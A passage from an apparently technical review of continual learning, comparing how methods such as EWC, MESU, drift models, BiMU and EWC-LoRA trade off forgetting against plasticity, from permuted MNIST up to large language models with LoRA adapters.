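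Random patterns are a hard case because nothing the network learned earlier helps with the next one. The derivation also assumes that a single pattern slightly constrains every direction in weight space, when it actually constrains only one. A learner with a weak prior and the full covariance matrix could fit roughly the first M patterns almost completely, using directions that earlier patterns had left free. The early slowdown therefore comes from the approximation. Learning slows later because few free directions remain.

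Raghunathan and colleagues also tracked the slowdown on permuted MNIST. Under EWC's penalty, a weight's effective learning rate is roughly η/(1 + λF), where η is the ordinary rate and F is the weight's accumulated Fisher information, so they counted each weight as 1/(1 + λF) of a fully plastic one and summed these fractions. The total fell throughout a sequence of 100 permutations in networks of fixed size, and a larger network only delayed the fall.

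Their remedy is to add hidden units during training. A layer grows when its units already produce largely independent activity patterns and the current task relies heavily on most of its weights. New units start with zero outgoing weights, so they don't change the network's outputs at first, and zero importance, so they can learn at full speed. After ten permutations, a growing network with two hidden layers and about 49,000 weights reached 79.4% accuracy, while a fixed network with 55,000 reached 73.3%. After 50 permutations, the growing network's average accuracy was only about 48%, though it still beat a fixed network that had the same final size from the start. Growth avoids the choice of what to forget, but in the toy problem the number of units has to rise in proportion to the number of tasks.

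### The defence of a shrinking learning rate

When a learner estimates a fixed quantity from equally reliable observations, the hundredth observation should move the estimate a hundredth of the way toward its own value. Moving it further would give that observation more influence than each of the other 99. The same reasoning applies to a network's weights if all tasks matter equally and one setting of the weights fits them all. A small learning rate then means the learner already has most of the evidence it needs.

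*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this position a formal basis by proving that exact Bayesian updating does not forget. Under its definition, which doesn't depend on accuracy, a learner forgets, roughly, if updating on data drawn from its own predictions changes those predictions on average, because such data contain nothing it did not already expect.

For example, suppose a learner predicting coin tosses starts with a prior equivalent to one head and one tail, then sees six heads and two tails. It gives the next toss a 7/10 chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 8/11, and another tail would lower it to 7/11. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, these average to 0.7 again. If the learner instead halved its counts of past tosses before each update but kept its prior intact, the average would fall to about 0.67, because it would have discarded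 information without gaining any in return.

The theorem concerns only the learner's consistency with its own beliefs, so it doesn't show that those beliefs are worth keeping. In experiments with ordinary neural networks, Sanati and colleagues found that the least forgetful learners were not the most efficient to train. Approximate learners may therefore gain from some forgetting even though an exact one never forgets.

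### Weights that drift

The averaging argument fails if the quantity changes over time, because old observations then describe a value that no longer holds. A learner can build this into its model and go on following Bayes' rule. Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, do so for the last layer of a network, assuming that each weight w drifts between observations:

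w_new = γ w_old + random noise with variance (1 − γ²)σ_p²

Here σ_p² is the variance of the original prior, which has mean 0, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Before each new observation, the learner allows for the drift by changing its Gaussian for the weight:

mean ← γ × mean

variance ← γ² × variance + (1 − γ²)σ_p²

It then updates on the observation in the usual way. This two-step procedure is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity. With γ = 1 it reduces to plain Bayesian updating, and with γ = 0 it resets every weight to the prior. If the prior variance is 1 and γ is 0.99, a weight with variance 0.01 rises to 0.03 before the next observation arrives, so its learning rate roughly triples.

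The drift model weakens the idea that Bayes' rule requires a learner to keep everything. The model assumes that the weights move, so old evidence loses value, and Bayes' rule accounts for this exactly. Plain sequential updating keeps everything only because it assumes one fixed θ.

### A posterior with a limited memory

Bonnet and colleagues reach a similar update without modelling drift. Their method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), aims for the posterior given only the last N batches. When a new batch arrives, the learner should multiply by its likelihood and divide by the likelihood of the batch that drops out of the window. It no longer has the old batch, so MESU assumes that every batch in the window constrained the weights equally. The window's combined likelihood is the old posterior divided by the original prior, and one batch's share is the Nth root of that ratio.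 Dividing this share out gives

new posterior ∝ p(D_t|θ) × (old posterior)^(1−1/N) × (original prior)^(1/N)

Bonnet and colleagues describe the assumption as equal marginal likelihoods, meaning that each batch is equally probable overall. But the step needs the stronger assumption that each batch favours the same weights to the same degree. This stronger assumption is false when the tasks differ, which is when forgetting matters most.

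For a single weight with standard deviation σ and a new batch of curvature h, the formula becomes

1/σ² ← (1 − 1/N)/σ² + 1/(Nσ_p²) + h

If each batch changes the distribution only slightly, the updates to the mean μ and the standard deviation are

Δμ = −σ²g + σ²(μ_p − μ)/(Nσ_p²)

Δσ = −½σ²c + σ(σ_p² − σ²)/(2Nσ_p²)

where g and c are the derivatives of the average loss with respect to μ and σ, and μ_p is the prior mean. The first term of each update is the variance-scaled learning described earlier, and the second pulls the weight back towards the prior. The variance settles where the two effects balance:

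σ² = 1/(Nh + 1/σ_p²)

With a prior variance of 1 and unit curvature per batch, plain updating reduces the variance to 1/10,001 after 10,000 batches, and it keeps falling. With N = 1,000, the variance is about 1/1,001 after the same number of batches and stays there.

In MESU, each new batch multiplies the evidence from every earlier batch by 1 − 1/N, where N is what Bonnet and colleagues call a memory window. About 37% of a batch's evidence remains after N more batches and 14% after 2N, so old data fades gradually but never disappears completely.

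To see the drawback of fading, suppose each batch has the loss ½(w − target)², where w is the weight and the target is 0 for those 10,000 batches and 1 for the next 1,000.

| | No forgetting | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after the new task | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Total loss over all 11,000 batches | 455 | 2,063 |
| Loss on another batch of the new task | 0.41 | 0.07 |

Plain updating is far better than MESU if the old batches still matter, but far worse if only the new task does. A learner can't tell from the 11,000 batches which is the case.

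### When the variances collapse

Forgetting also helps when a network trains repeatedly on the same data, because plain updating counts each pass as new evidence. Bonnet and colleagues trained networks on MNIST for 1,000 passes and tested whether their uncertainty could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Under the diagonal version of FOO-VB, which never forgets, the variances collapsed and the uncertainty stopped being informative. MESU's variances did not collapse, and it still separated the images almost perfectly. When the researchers set N to 10¹⁵, which effectively turns forgetting off, MESU's variances collapsed too, so the forgetting term explains the difference.

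Bonnet and colleagues trained on one image at a time with N = 180,000, which limits the accumulated evidence to about three passes' worth. The learner needs this limit only because it wrongly counts each image again on every pass. Since the data never changed, the limit isn't evidence that a learner should discard information.

### Results on 200 tasks

The main test of MESU was a sequence of 200 permutations of MNIST. The network had only 50 hidden units and was trained on each image once. N was 300,000, the number of images in five tasks. On the main measure, average accuracy over the last five tasks, MESU reached 91.3%, online EWC 88.5% and SI 87.0%. Online EWC and SI also required a signal at the end of each task.

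FOO-VB became so rigid that it could learn the latest permutations to only about 70% accuracy. Bonnet and colleagues call this catastrophic remembering. MESU does better if only recent tasks count, but FOO-VB, which never forgot, was more accurate on average over all 200 tasks. That average is the more relevant measure when the aim is to stay good at every task, as it usually is in continual learning.

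In the comparison with online EWC, the two methods also forget at different rates. MESU's setting retains about 82% of the old evidence after each further task. The online EWC runs used a decay factor of 0.2, which in the usual formula retains only 20% of the old importance. That value came from a search over settings on the first ten tasks, and a slower decay might have done better on a five-task score.

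Forgetting helps partly because the network is small. Narrow networks did best on the last five tasks with a window of about five tasks, but wider ones benefited from windows of 20 or more. A more accurate posterior does not seem to remove the problem. Bonnet and colleagues report that the version of FOO-VB that keeps correlations between weights retains old tasks better but becomes even more rigid. In the toy problem, free directions delay the slowdown. The result may differ here because 200 permutations leave a small network with few free directions.

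MESU also did well on a sequence of eleven image tasks, CIFAR-10 followed by ten groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, with a separate output head for each. It had a higher average than EWC, SI and plain Adam, and beat both EWC and SI on all but three tasks. Bonnet and colleagues then split each task into up to 16 pieces and cycled through the tasks one piece at a time. EWC and SI did much worse, because they measure importance at task boundaries, which mostly no longer marked the end of a task. MESU beat Adam by 2 to 17 percentage points across the tasks.

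These runs, however, changed the derived update by multiplying its changes to the mean by 5 and its changes to the standard deviation by 66. By Bonnet and colleagues' formula, the standard deviations then adjust over about 7,600 batches, although N was 500,000. N was therefore a tuned setting in this experiment rather than the number of batches remembered.

### Binary weights and 1,000 tasks

*Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cottart, Ballet and colleagues, 2026) adapts MESU to networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so they take few resources to run on small devices. Each weight has a number λ that sets its probability of being +1. The weight's variance is 1/cosh²λ, which falls from 1 at λ = 0, where both values are equally likely, to about 0.01 at λ = 3. In these networks, variance collapse happens as accumulating evidence moves λ so far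 from zero that the weight almost never changes sign.

The new method, BiMU, changes λ by

Δλ = −η[g + (λ − λ_prior)/(N cosh²λ)]

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to λ, and λ_prior is the starting value. The second term is the forgetting. It becomes very weak when λ is large, so it is better at preventing a weight from freezing than at freeing one that has already frozen.

The step size η also depends on λ and on the gradient. With a maximum step size of 1 and λ = 2, the step size for a gradient of size 1 is about 0.88 if the gradient reinforces the weight's current sign and 0.20 if it opposes it. One contrary example therefore has little effect, but a long run of them can reverse the weight's sign.

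Cottart and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on 1,000 permutations of MNIST, again showing each image once. The table gives the average accuracy on the last five tasks.

| Method | Weights | Last five of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BiMU | Binary | 90.30% |
| BayesBiNN, a Bayesian method without forgetting | Binary | 41.12% |
| Ordinary binary training | Binary | 29.35% |
| MESU | Real-valued | 91.69% |
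| Online EWC | Real-valued | 81.78% |
| SI | Real-valued | 74.41% |
| Plain gradient descent | Real-valued | 66.64% |

Forgetting accounts for only part of BiMU's lead over BayesBiNN. In a shorter test with 100 tasks, Cottart and colleagues made N so large that BiMU behaved almost like cumulative learning, and it still reached 83.70%, compared with 67.91% for BayesBiNN. They attribute the remaining gap to the step size.

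The advantage also depends on the length of the stream. On OpenLORIS-Object, a set of household objects filmed under changing conditions, the networks learned 12 tasks using features from a pretrained network. With all 25,088 features, BiMU reached 90.62% and BayesBiNN 89.37%. Among the real-valued methods, MESU (87.84%) did no better than plain gradient descent (88.04%). With only 1,024 features, MESU reached 80.82% and plain gradient descent 62.31%, so protecting old weights helped mainly when the model had little capacity.

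### How different decay rules treat old evidence

Online EWC's decay factor, MESU's window and the drift model's γ all prevent precision from growing without limit, but their effects differ. The table assumes a prior variance of 1 and that each update adds the same curvature h. P is a weight's precision before the update. An update is a whole task in the two EWC rows, and a batch or a single observation in the MESU and drift rows.

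| Rule | Old precision becomes | Precision in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | P | Grows without limit |
| Online EWC with decay γ | γP | h/(1 − γ) |
| Moving average with factor α | αP, with new curvature counted as (1 − α)h | h |
| MESU | (1 − 1/N)P + 1/N | Nh + 1 |
| Drift model with coefficient γ | 1/(γ²/P + 1 − γ²) | About √(h/(1 − γ²)) for slow drift |

Raghunathan and colleagues used the moving-average version of online EWC in their experiments, with α = 0.9. Its total importance never exceeds that of one typical task, so it should not produce the endless 1/t decline they derived. The decline they measured must have other causes. One is that the average starts at zero and takes 20 tasks to reach 88% of its final level. Later tasks may also have had larger Fisher information or relied on different weights.

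The drift model differs most from the others in how it treats important weights. If one weight has 100 times the curvature of another, it ends up with about 100 times the precision under online EWC or MESU, but only about ten times under slow drift. Drift adds nearly the same variance to every precisely known weight, which is proportionally the largest increase for the weights with the least variance. The square root of the Fisher information, which Benzing found to work about as well as the Fisher itself, gives the same tenfold ratio.

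The rules also treat the old values of the weights differently. Online EWC weakens the quadratic penalty but keeps it centred on the latest weights. MESU and the drift model also pull each mean back towards the prior, so a weight that no recent task uses gradually returns to its starting distribution.

Titsias and colleagues start γ at 1 and, after each new label, adjust it in the direction that would have given that label a higher probability. If the old weights suddenly predict badly, γ falls and the learner forgets faster. This method is appealing because it uses only data that the learner sees anyway. But it adjusts γ only to improve accuracy on the next example, without accounting for the benefit of remembering a task that may return much later. The same γ also applies to all the last-layer weights, including those whose best values have not changed.

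### A different loss of plasticity

Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones. High precision can't explain the decline, because these networks had no prior from earlier tasks, and therefore no stored precision or penalty.

One possible cause is ReLU units that output zero for every input. Their incoming weights have no Fisher information but also receive no gradient, so a count of plastic weights based on Fisher information would include weights that training can't move. This may partly explain a result from the 100-task test by Raghunathan and colleagues. The growing network and a fixed network of about the same final size ended with similar plastic counts, but the growing one was more accurate. The researchers suggest that new units are more useful than old ones that were merely left unprotected.

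The remedies differ too. Dohare and colleagues periodically reset weights that responded little to the gradients. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* interprets such a reset as raising the uncertainty of a weight that hardly affects the loss. In its equations, a weight's variance rises when the loss is nearly flat along that weight, and also when the mean is changing quickly, as it may just after a task switch. The first effect comes from a term the paper adds to favour high uncertainty. Bayes' rule with fixed weights has no such term, so this is an argument for a modified objective. EWC also holds in place the weights that old tasks use, and resetting unused weights does not free them.

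In very small networks, protecting old knowledge seems to be the larger cause of rigidity. Cottart and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 tasks and scored how close its learning on late tasks came to its earlier best. A higher score means less rigidity. Plain gradient descent scored 43.5, online EWC 6.6 and MESU 261.

A simple test could separate the two causes in a given network. Late in a sequence of tasks, researchers would remove the penalty, or restore the prior variances, and measure how quickly the network learns one more task. If it learns as fast as a newly initialised network, high precision was responsible. If it is still slow, the weights themselves have become hard to train, and changing the forgetting rate would not help.

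### What should set the forgetting rate

The choice depends mostly on whether old tasks will matter again. A single fading rate suits a spam filter, which may never need to recognise the tricks of ten years ago, better than a medical system, which must still recognise a disease it last saw that long ago. Bonnet and colleagues suggest combining MESU with a few stored examples of rare but critical cases, which would let most of the past fade without losing those cases.

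Permuted MNIST can't test whether forgetting helps when the world changes. Drift in the sense of the Kalman filter would require the correct answer for the same input to change, but an old permutation never becomes wrong, and a large enough network could handle all 200 of them. MESU's results on this benchmark show that forgetting can free a small network to learn recent tasks, even though the old tasks haven't gone out of date.

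An experiment could vary these factors independently. Researchers would build one stream in which old tasks stay valid and another in which some labels change meaning, and fix in advance how often each task returns in both. They would then train networks of several widths with a range of values of N, weighting each task's score by how often it returns. If the best N keeps growing with width on the first stream, forgetting was only compensating for limited capacity, and a larger network would be the better remedy. If the best N stays finite on the second stream even in very wide networks, the reason is drift, and the learner's model should include it.

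## Does weight protection hold up in large pretrained models?

Large pretrained models should suit EWC in one respect, because they have billions of weights and the argument from surplus weights applies more strongly to them than to a network with 50 hidden units. But the data that gave these models their existing abilities are usually unavailable, and storing two extra numbers for every weight takes a lot of memory.

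### Missing data and storage

By Bayes' rule, the prior for the first new task should be the posterior from pretraining. To approximate that posterior, EWC would have to measure the Fisher information on the pretraining data, which developers rarely release. Without this step, EWC applies no penalty during the first new task. Later penalties protect the earlier new tasks, but they protect the model's general abilities only where those abilities rely on the same weights.

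At 16 bits each, an anchor and a precision take 4 bytes per weight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 28 GB for them, on top of 14 GB for the weights. Storing a separate penalty for each of 100 tasks would take 2.8 TB, whereas online EWC keeps a single penalty and stays at 28 GB.

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all 2 billion weights of a language model while continuing its pretraining on Lithuanian web text. They measured the weights' importance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, in place of the missing original training data. They tried five penalty strengths from 10² to 10¹².

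Without a penalty, the model's accuracy dropped significantly, and it lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. EWC reduced forgetting of English on all seven benchmarks and improved Lithuanian accuracy on five of them. Penalty strengths above 10⁶ preserved the model's mathematical ability, but the highest strength left the model almost unchanged.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The experiment had only one new task, and it used MMLU both to set the importance values and as one of the seven benchmarks. It also had no uniform penalty for comparison, so it can't show that the importance values mattered.

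A language model could also generate text to replace the missing data, an approach Šliogeris and colleagues plan to explore. This would suit the Fisher information, which is defined using labels drawn from the model. However, the estimate would cover only what the model tends to write and might miss rarely used skills.

### Low-rank adapters

Many people avoid the storage cost by training far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

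W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 32, then B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Together they hold about 262,000 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as W₀. B usually starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins.

LoRA's low rank already limits forgetting to some extent. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes the low rank as a cap on how much the model can change per task, which makes LoRA learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a solvable model with two tasks. In this model, a higher rank helps with the new task only until the rank matches that task's dimensionality, but forgetting keeps growing with rank.

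Over a sequence of tasks, a learner can keep training one shared adapter, or it can merge each adapter by adding BA to W₀ after each task and then start a new one. Merging lets the total weight change have a higher rank than any one adapter, but it complicates weight protection.

### Importance values after a merge

The problem is easiest to see with a single weight, w = w₀ + ba. Suppose task A ends with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and the task's loss has curvature 1 with respect to w. Changing b by a small amount changes w by twice that amount, so the importance of b is 2² = 4. The importance of a is 0.5² = 0.25.

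The learner now merges the adapter, which raises w₀ by 1, and starts a new one with a = 0.1 and b = 0. A change in b now moves w by only a tenth of that amount, so b's importance should be 0.01. If the learner keeps the stored value of 4, it protects b 400 times too strongly. The old anchors are also wrong, because they pull a towards 2 and b towards 0.5, which would add task A's change to w a second time.

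Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, describe this mismatch in their code, which matches old importance values and anchors to new adapter entries by row and column. Correcting the mismatch would require converting the whole importance matrix to the new coordinates. The converted matrix generally has off-diagonal entries, which a diagonal method can't store.

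Bayesian adapters replace the single trained adapter with a distribution over matrix A, matrix B or both, which is much easier to approximate than a posterior over the full model (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, 2026). *BaRA* (2026) lists several versions, including Laplace-LoRA, which fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian after training, and BLoB, which learns means and covariances during training. These methods mainly aim to estimate the uncertainty in predictions better.

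A natural extension would be to use one task's adapter posterior as the next task's prior, but this works only if the adapter is kept between tasks. The posterior also has an awkward shape, because doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged. And since it treats W₀ as fixed, it doesn't capture how firmly pretraining determined each weight.

### EWC on the full weight matrix

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, avoid the mismatch by measuring importance for the entries of W instead of those of A and B. Their method, EWC-LoRA, minimises

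L(A, B) = L_new(A, B) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (BA)ᵢ²

where Fᵢ is the accumulated Fisher information for entry i of the full matrix. After each task the learner merges the adapter and starts a new one. The stored values keep their meaning because the entries of W stay the same. The frozen weights also serve as the anchor, so the learner stores only the Fisher information, at most 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights.

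EWC-LoRA was tested on a pretrained vision model that learned image classes in sequence without task labels. The table gives final accuracy after ten tasks, or five for DomainNet. The third row gives the best score among the seven rival methods for each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 82.99% | 69.79% | 64.87% | 40.01% |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91% | 73.46% | 72.86% | 59.89% |
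| Best rival | 87.65% | 71.27% | 78.72% | 57.62% |
| Joint training | 92.82% | 76.84% | 81.69% | 65.01% |

EWC-LoRA gained about nine points over plain LoRA on average and beat every other method on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100, penalizing A and B separately gave 86.41%, and measuring importance in the full matrix instead added 1.5 points. Training took only slightly longer than with plain LoRA, but memory use rose from about 18 GB to 24 GB.

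EWC-LoRA's lead over plain LoRA grew with the number of tasks. When Zheng and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 and 20 tasks, the lead was 2.8, 4.9 and 10.7 points. EWC-LoRA's accuracy still fell from 89.98% to 85.46%, and the researchers warn that the Fisher estimates get worse as the sequence grows.

Sequential Bayesian updating calls for summing the Fisher information from all past tasks, but on ten similar tasks, the latest task's term alone seems to provide most of the benefit. A single run that kept only this term reached 86.63% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.64% when the learner kept the full sum.

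EWC-LoRA also worked on language models. On sequences of four text-classification tasks, it averaged 76.39% with T5-large, against 75.01% for O-LoRA, a method that gives each task its own adapter and discourages overlap between them. With a 1-billion-weight Llama model, the scores were 63.08% and 60.01%. The comparison has no plain LoRA baseline, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

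### One hundred tasks of memorisation

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues was far harder. A language model with 4 billion weights learned 100 sets of questions and answers, one set at a time, without task labels or stored examples. The researchers then asked it the same questions again. They used three datasets:

- Symbol-QA has 10,000 random pairs, each linking a six-character key to a four-character value.
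- LLM-QA has 10,000 questions about invented people, places and things, with one topic per task.
- Real-QA has 5,000 questions from public datasets, all of which the model had failed to answer in five attempts before training.

The main experiment tested all 16 combinations of four mechanisms, running each combination with three random seeds. The first mechanism was SI's penalty. The second was replay, in which the previous model generated 300 question-and-answer texts before each new task. The third was self-distillation, which keeps the model's predictions on the new task's texts close to the previous model's. The fourth was merging the adapter after each task instead of sharing one throughout.

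Plain fine-tuning with a shared adapter retained 1.2% on average. A model that remembered only the last task perfectly would retain 1%, so this model had forgotten almost everything from earlier tasks. The table shows final accuracy for selected methods, including online EWC, which the researchers tested outside the main experiment.

| Method | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
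| SI | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Merging | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Self-distillation | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merging | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| Replay, merging and SI | 15.7% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Replay, merging and self-distillation | 23.2% | 33.0% | 39.0% |
| All four mechanisms | 18.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% |

Replay was the best single mechanism on every dataset, and weight protection alone was almost useless. The model learned nearly every new task perfectly under most methods, so the low scores reflect forgetting. Combining mechanisms slowed the forgetting but did not stop it. Accuracy on a task fell by half after one or two more tasks under plain fine-tuning, and after 19 to 44 more tasks under the best combination for each dataset.

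SI looks better when combined with other mechanisms. The next table gives each mechanism's average effect in percentage points, comparing the eight methods that include it with the eight that do not.

| Mechanism | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | +9.5 | +18.5 | +19.3 |
| Merging | +5.9 | +14.9 | +20.5 |
| Self-distillation | +5.7 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| SI | +0.3 | +5.8 | +6.3 |

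SI had a near-zero overall effect on Symbol-QA because two opposite results nearly cancelled out. It improved performance by 3.4 points on average with a shared adapter but reduced it by 2.7 points with merging, as one would expect from the mismatched importance values. On the other two datasets, SI added about six points with either method.

That last result is hard to explain as Bayesian updating, since the importance values and anchors no longer describe the same quantities after a merge. They may still carry some information, because each column of A corresponds to the same layer input before and after a merge, and each row of B to the same layer output. SI might also help simply by limiting large changes to the adapter.

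With online EWC, the model learned each new LLM-QA task to only 89% accuracy and then forgot nearly all of it, so the penalty hindered learning but did little to protect old answers. Changing the penalty's strength would probably not fix both problems. The paper is inconsistent about whether this run merged its adapters, so a mismatch in how they were handled may have contributed to the poor results.

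The way the researchers estimated importance may be another cause. They used the empirical Fisher on whole texts, including the questions. After ten passes the model predicted the answers almost perfectly, so the answers' gradients had nearly vanished, the problem EWC-DR tries to fix. On Symbol-QA, most of the importance probably came from the unpredictable characters in the keys, although the model needed to remember the values.

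General ability fell sharply under every method tested. The original model averaged 69.4% on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. After training on LLM-QA and Real-QA, the leading combinations with merging averaged about 13%. Replacing merging with O-LoRA, which stores an adapter for every task, raised the average to 26.8% and 28.8%, respectively. After training on Symbol-QA, the average was below 8% with either merging or O-LoRA.

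None of the methods had a prior from pretraining, so this collapse is not a fair test of one. SI and online EWC both started with zero importance for every weight. Replay generated texts in the format of the new tasks, so it probably did little to rehearse older skills.

### EWC as a baseline

*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SVC and uses EWC as a baseline. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights learned eight tasks, including summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. The table averages results over the four models and three task orders. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tests whether the models retain earlier abilities.

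| Method | Score on the eight tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 32.4 | 7.7% |
| Full fine-tuning with EWC | 34.7 | 7.8% |
| Replay of 1% of the old task data | 39.0 | 4.7% |
| One shared LoRA adapter | 46.0 | 42.7% |
| SVC | 52.0 | 58.3% |

Wang and colleagues found that EWC gained about two points on the new tasks and nothing on mathematics. Restricting training to a small adapter preserved far more. But they gave EWC no importance values for pretraining, so it could not directly protect performance on mathematics.

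They also used a single penalty strength, λ = 0.5, as three of them had in an earlier paper, *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025). Their formula has no factor of ½, so this corresponds to λ = 1 in the Bayesian derivation, which is usually far too weak in practice. Zheng and colleagues got their best results with λ near 10⁷, using the empirical Fisher. Liu and Chang note that EWC is now a common baseline for models that combine images and text, so a poorly tuned version could make many comparisons misleading.

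The SVC experiments give better evidence on whether selective protection can work at this scale. SVC breaks each weight matrix into components that each connect one input direction to one output direction. It uses 30,000 samples of general text and code to estimate how much the layer's outputs would change if each component were trained, and then lets only selected components change direction. To test this estimate, the researchers trained the same number of components each time but chose them by the size of the estimated change. When they trained the components with the largest estimated changes, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 2.65% on GSM8K and 29.27 on the new tasks. When they trained those with the smallest, it scored 51.40% and 51.12.

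So some directions matter much more than others to a large model's existing abilities, and public text can help identify them. But the estimate also rises with the size of the new task's gradient, so part of the difference may come from how far each component moved. Because the estimate measures the sensitivity of outputs, the result supports selective protection but not the Bayesian interpretation in particular.

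### Why the results differ

The studies differ in more than the number of tasks.

| Study | Model size | New tasks | Nonzero penalty strengths tried | Benefit of weight protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Šliogeris and colleagues | 2 billion | 1 | Five, from 10² to 10¹² | Less forgetting on all seven English benchmarks |
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to about 1 billion | 4 to 20 | A range from 10 to 10¹⁰ | About nine points over plain LoRA on images |
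| Wang and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | 8 | One | About two points on new tasks, none on mathematics |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 | One for SI and one for online EWC | Little alone, about six points on average with natural-language questions |

Both favourable studies searched over penalty strengths, but neither unfavourable study did. Zhang and colleagues did search over settings for replay and self-distillation, so their comparison may understate what weight protection can do.

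Task similarity probably matters more than the number of tasks. The number matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because EWC-LoRA's lead grew as the sequence got longer. A pretrained vision model already has features that separate most objects, so each new set of classes requires only modest changes. Even plain fine-tuning without LoRA kept 79% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ten tasks. Random keys and values share no such structure, so every new pair needs its own change to the weights.

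Memorised answers are also easier to disrupt than a skill. A classifier can tolerate some drift as long as the correct class keeps the highest score, whereas a four-character answer is wrong if one character changes. Lack of capacity probably didn't cause the forgetting, because the 10,000 values in Symbol-QA contain only about 240,000 bits of information, which is tiny for a model with 4 billion weights. Joint training on all 100 tasks would confirm this, but the study doesn't include it.

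Protecting too many weights may also be a problem. *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) reports that penalising changes to every weight of a large model over a long sequence hindered new learning. Its method instead penalises changes only to weights that are consistently important.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would run EWC-LoRA on the 100-task datasets and on an equally long sequence of skills, such as classification and translation. Researchers would train the same model on both, with and without replay, and test it after 10, 20, 50 and 100 tasks. They would tune the strength of every penalty and include joint training as an upper limit.

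The main baselines for EWC-LoRA should be two other penalties on the same full weight matrix. One would protect all weights equally. The other would use EWC-LoRA's importance values randomly shuffled within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys the information about which weights matter. If EWC-LoRA clearly beat both, the importance values would explain its advantage. If all three did equally well, penalizing changes to the weights would be enough, and the 14 GB of Fisher information would be unnecessary.

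Experiments should also test each penalty with and without a starting estimate of weight importance from general text, then measure the model's mathematical ability and general knowledge. This would show whether general ability collapses because the prior leaves out pretraining, or whether even a reasonable estimate of that prior fails to protect a model through 100 rounds of training.
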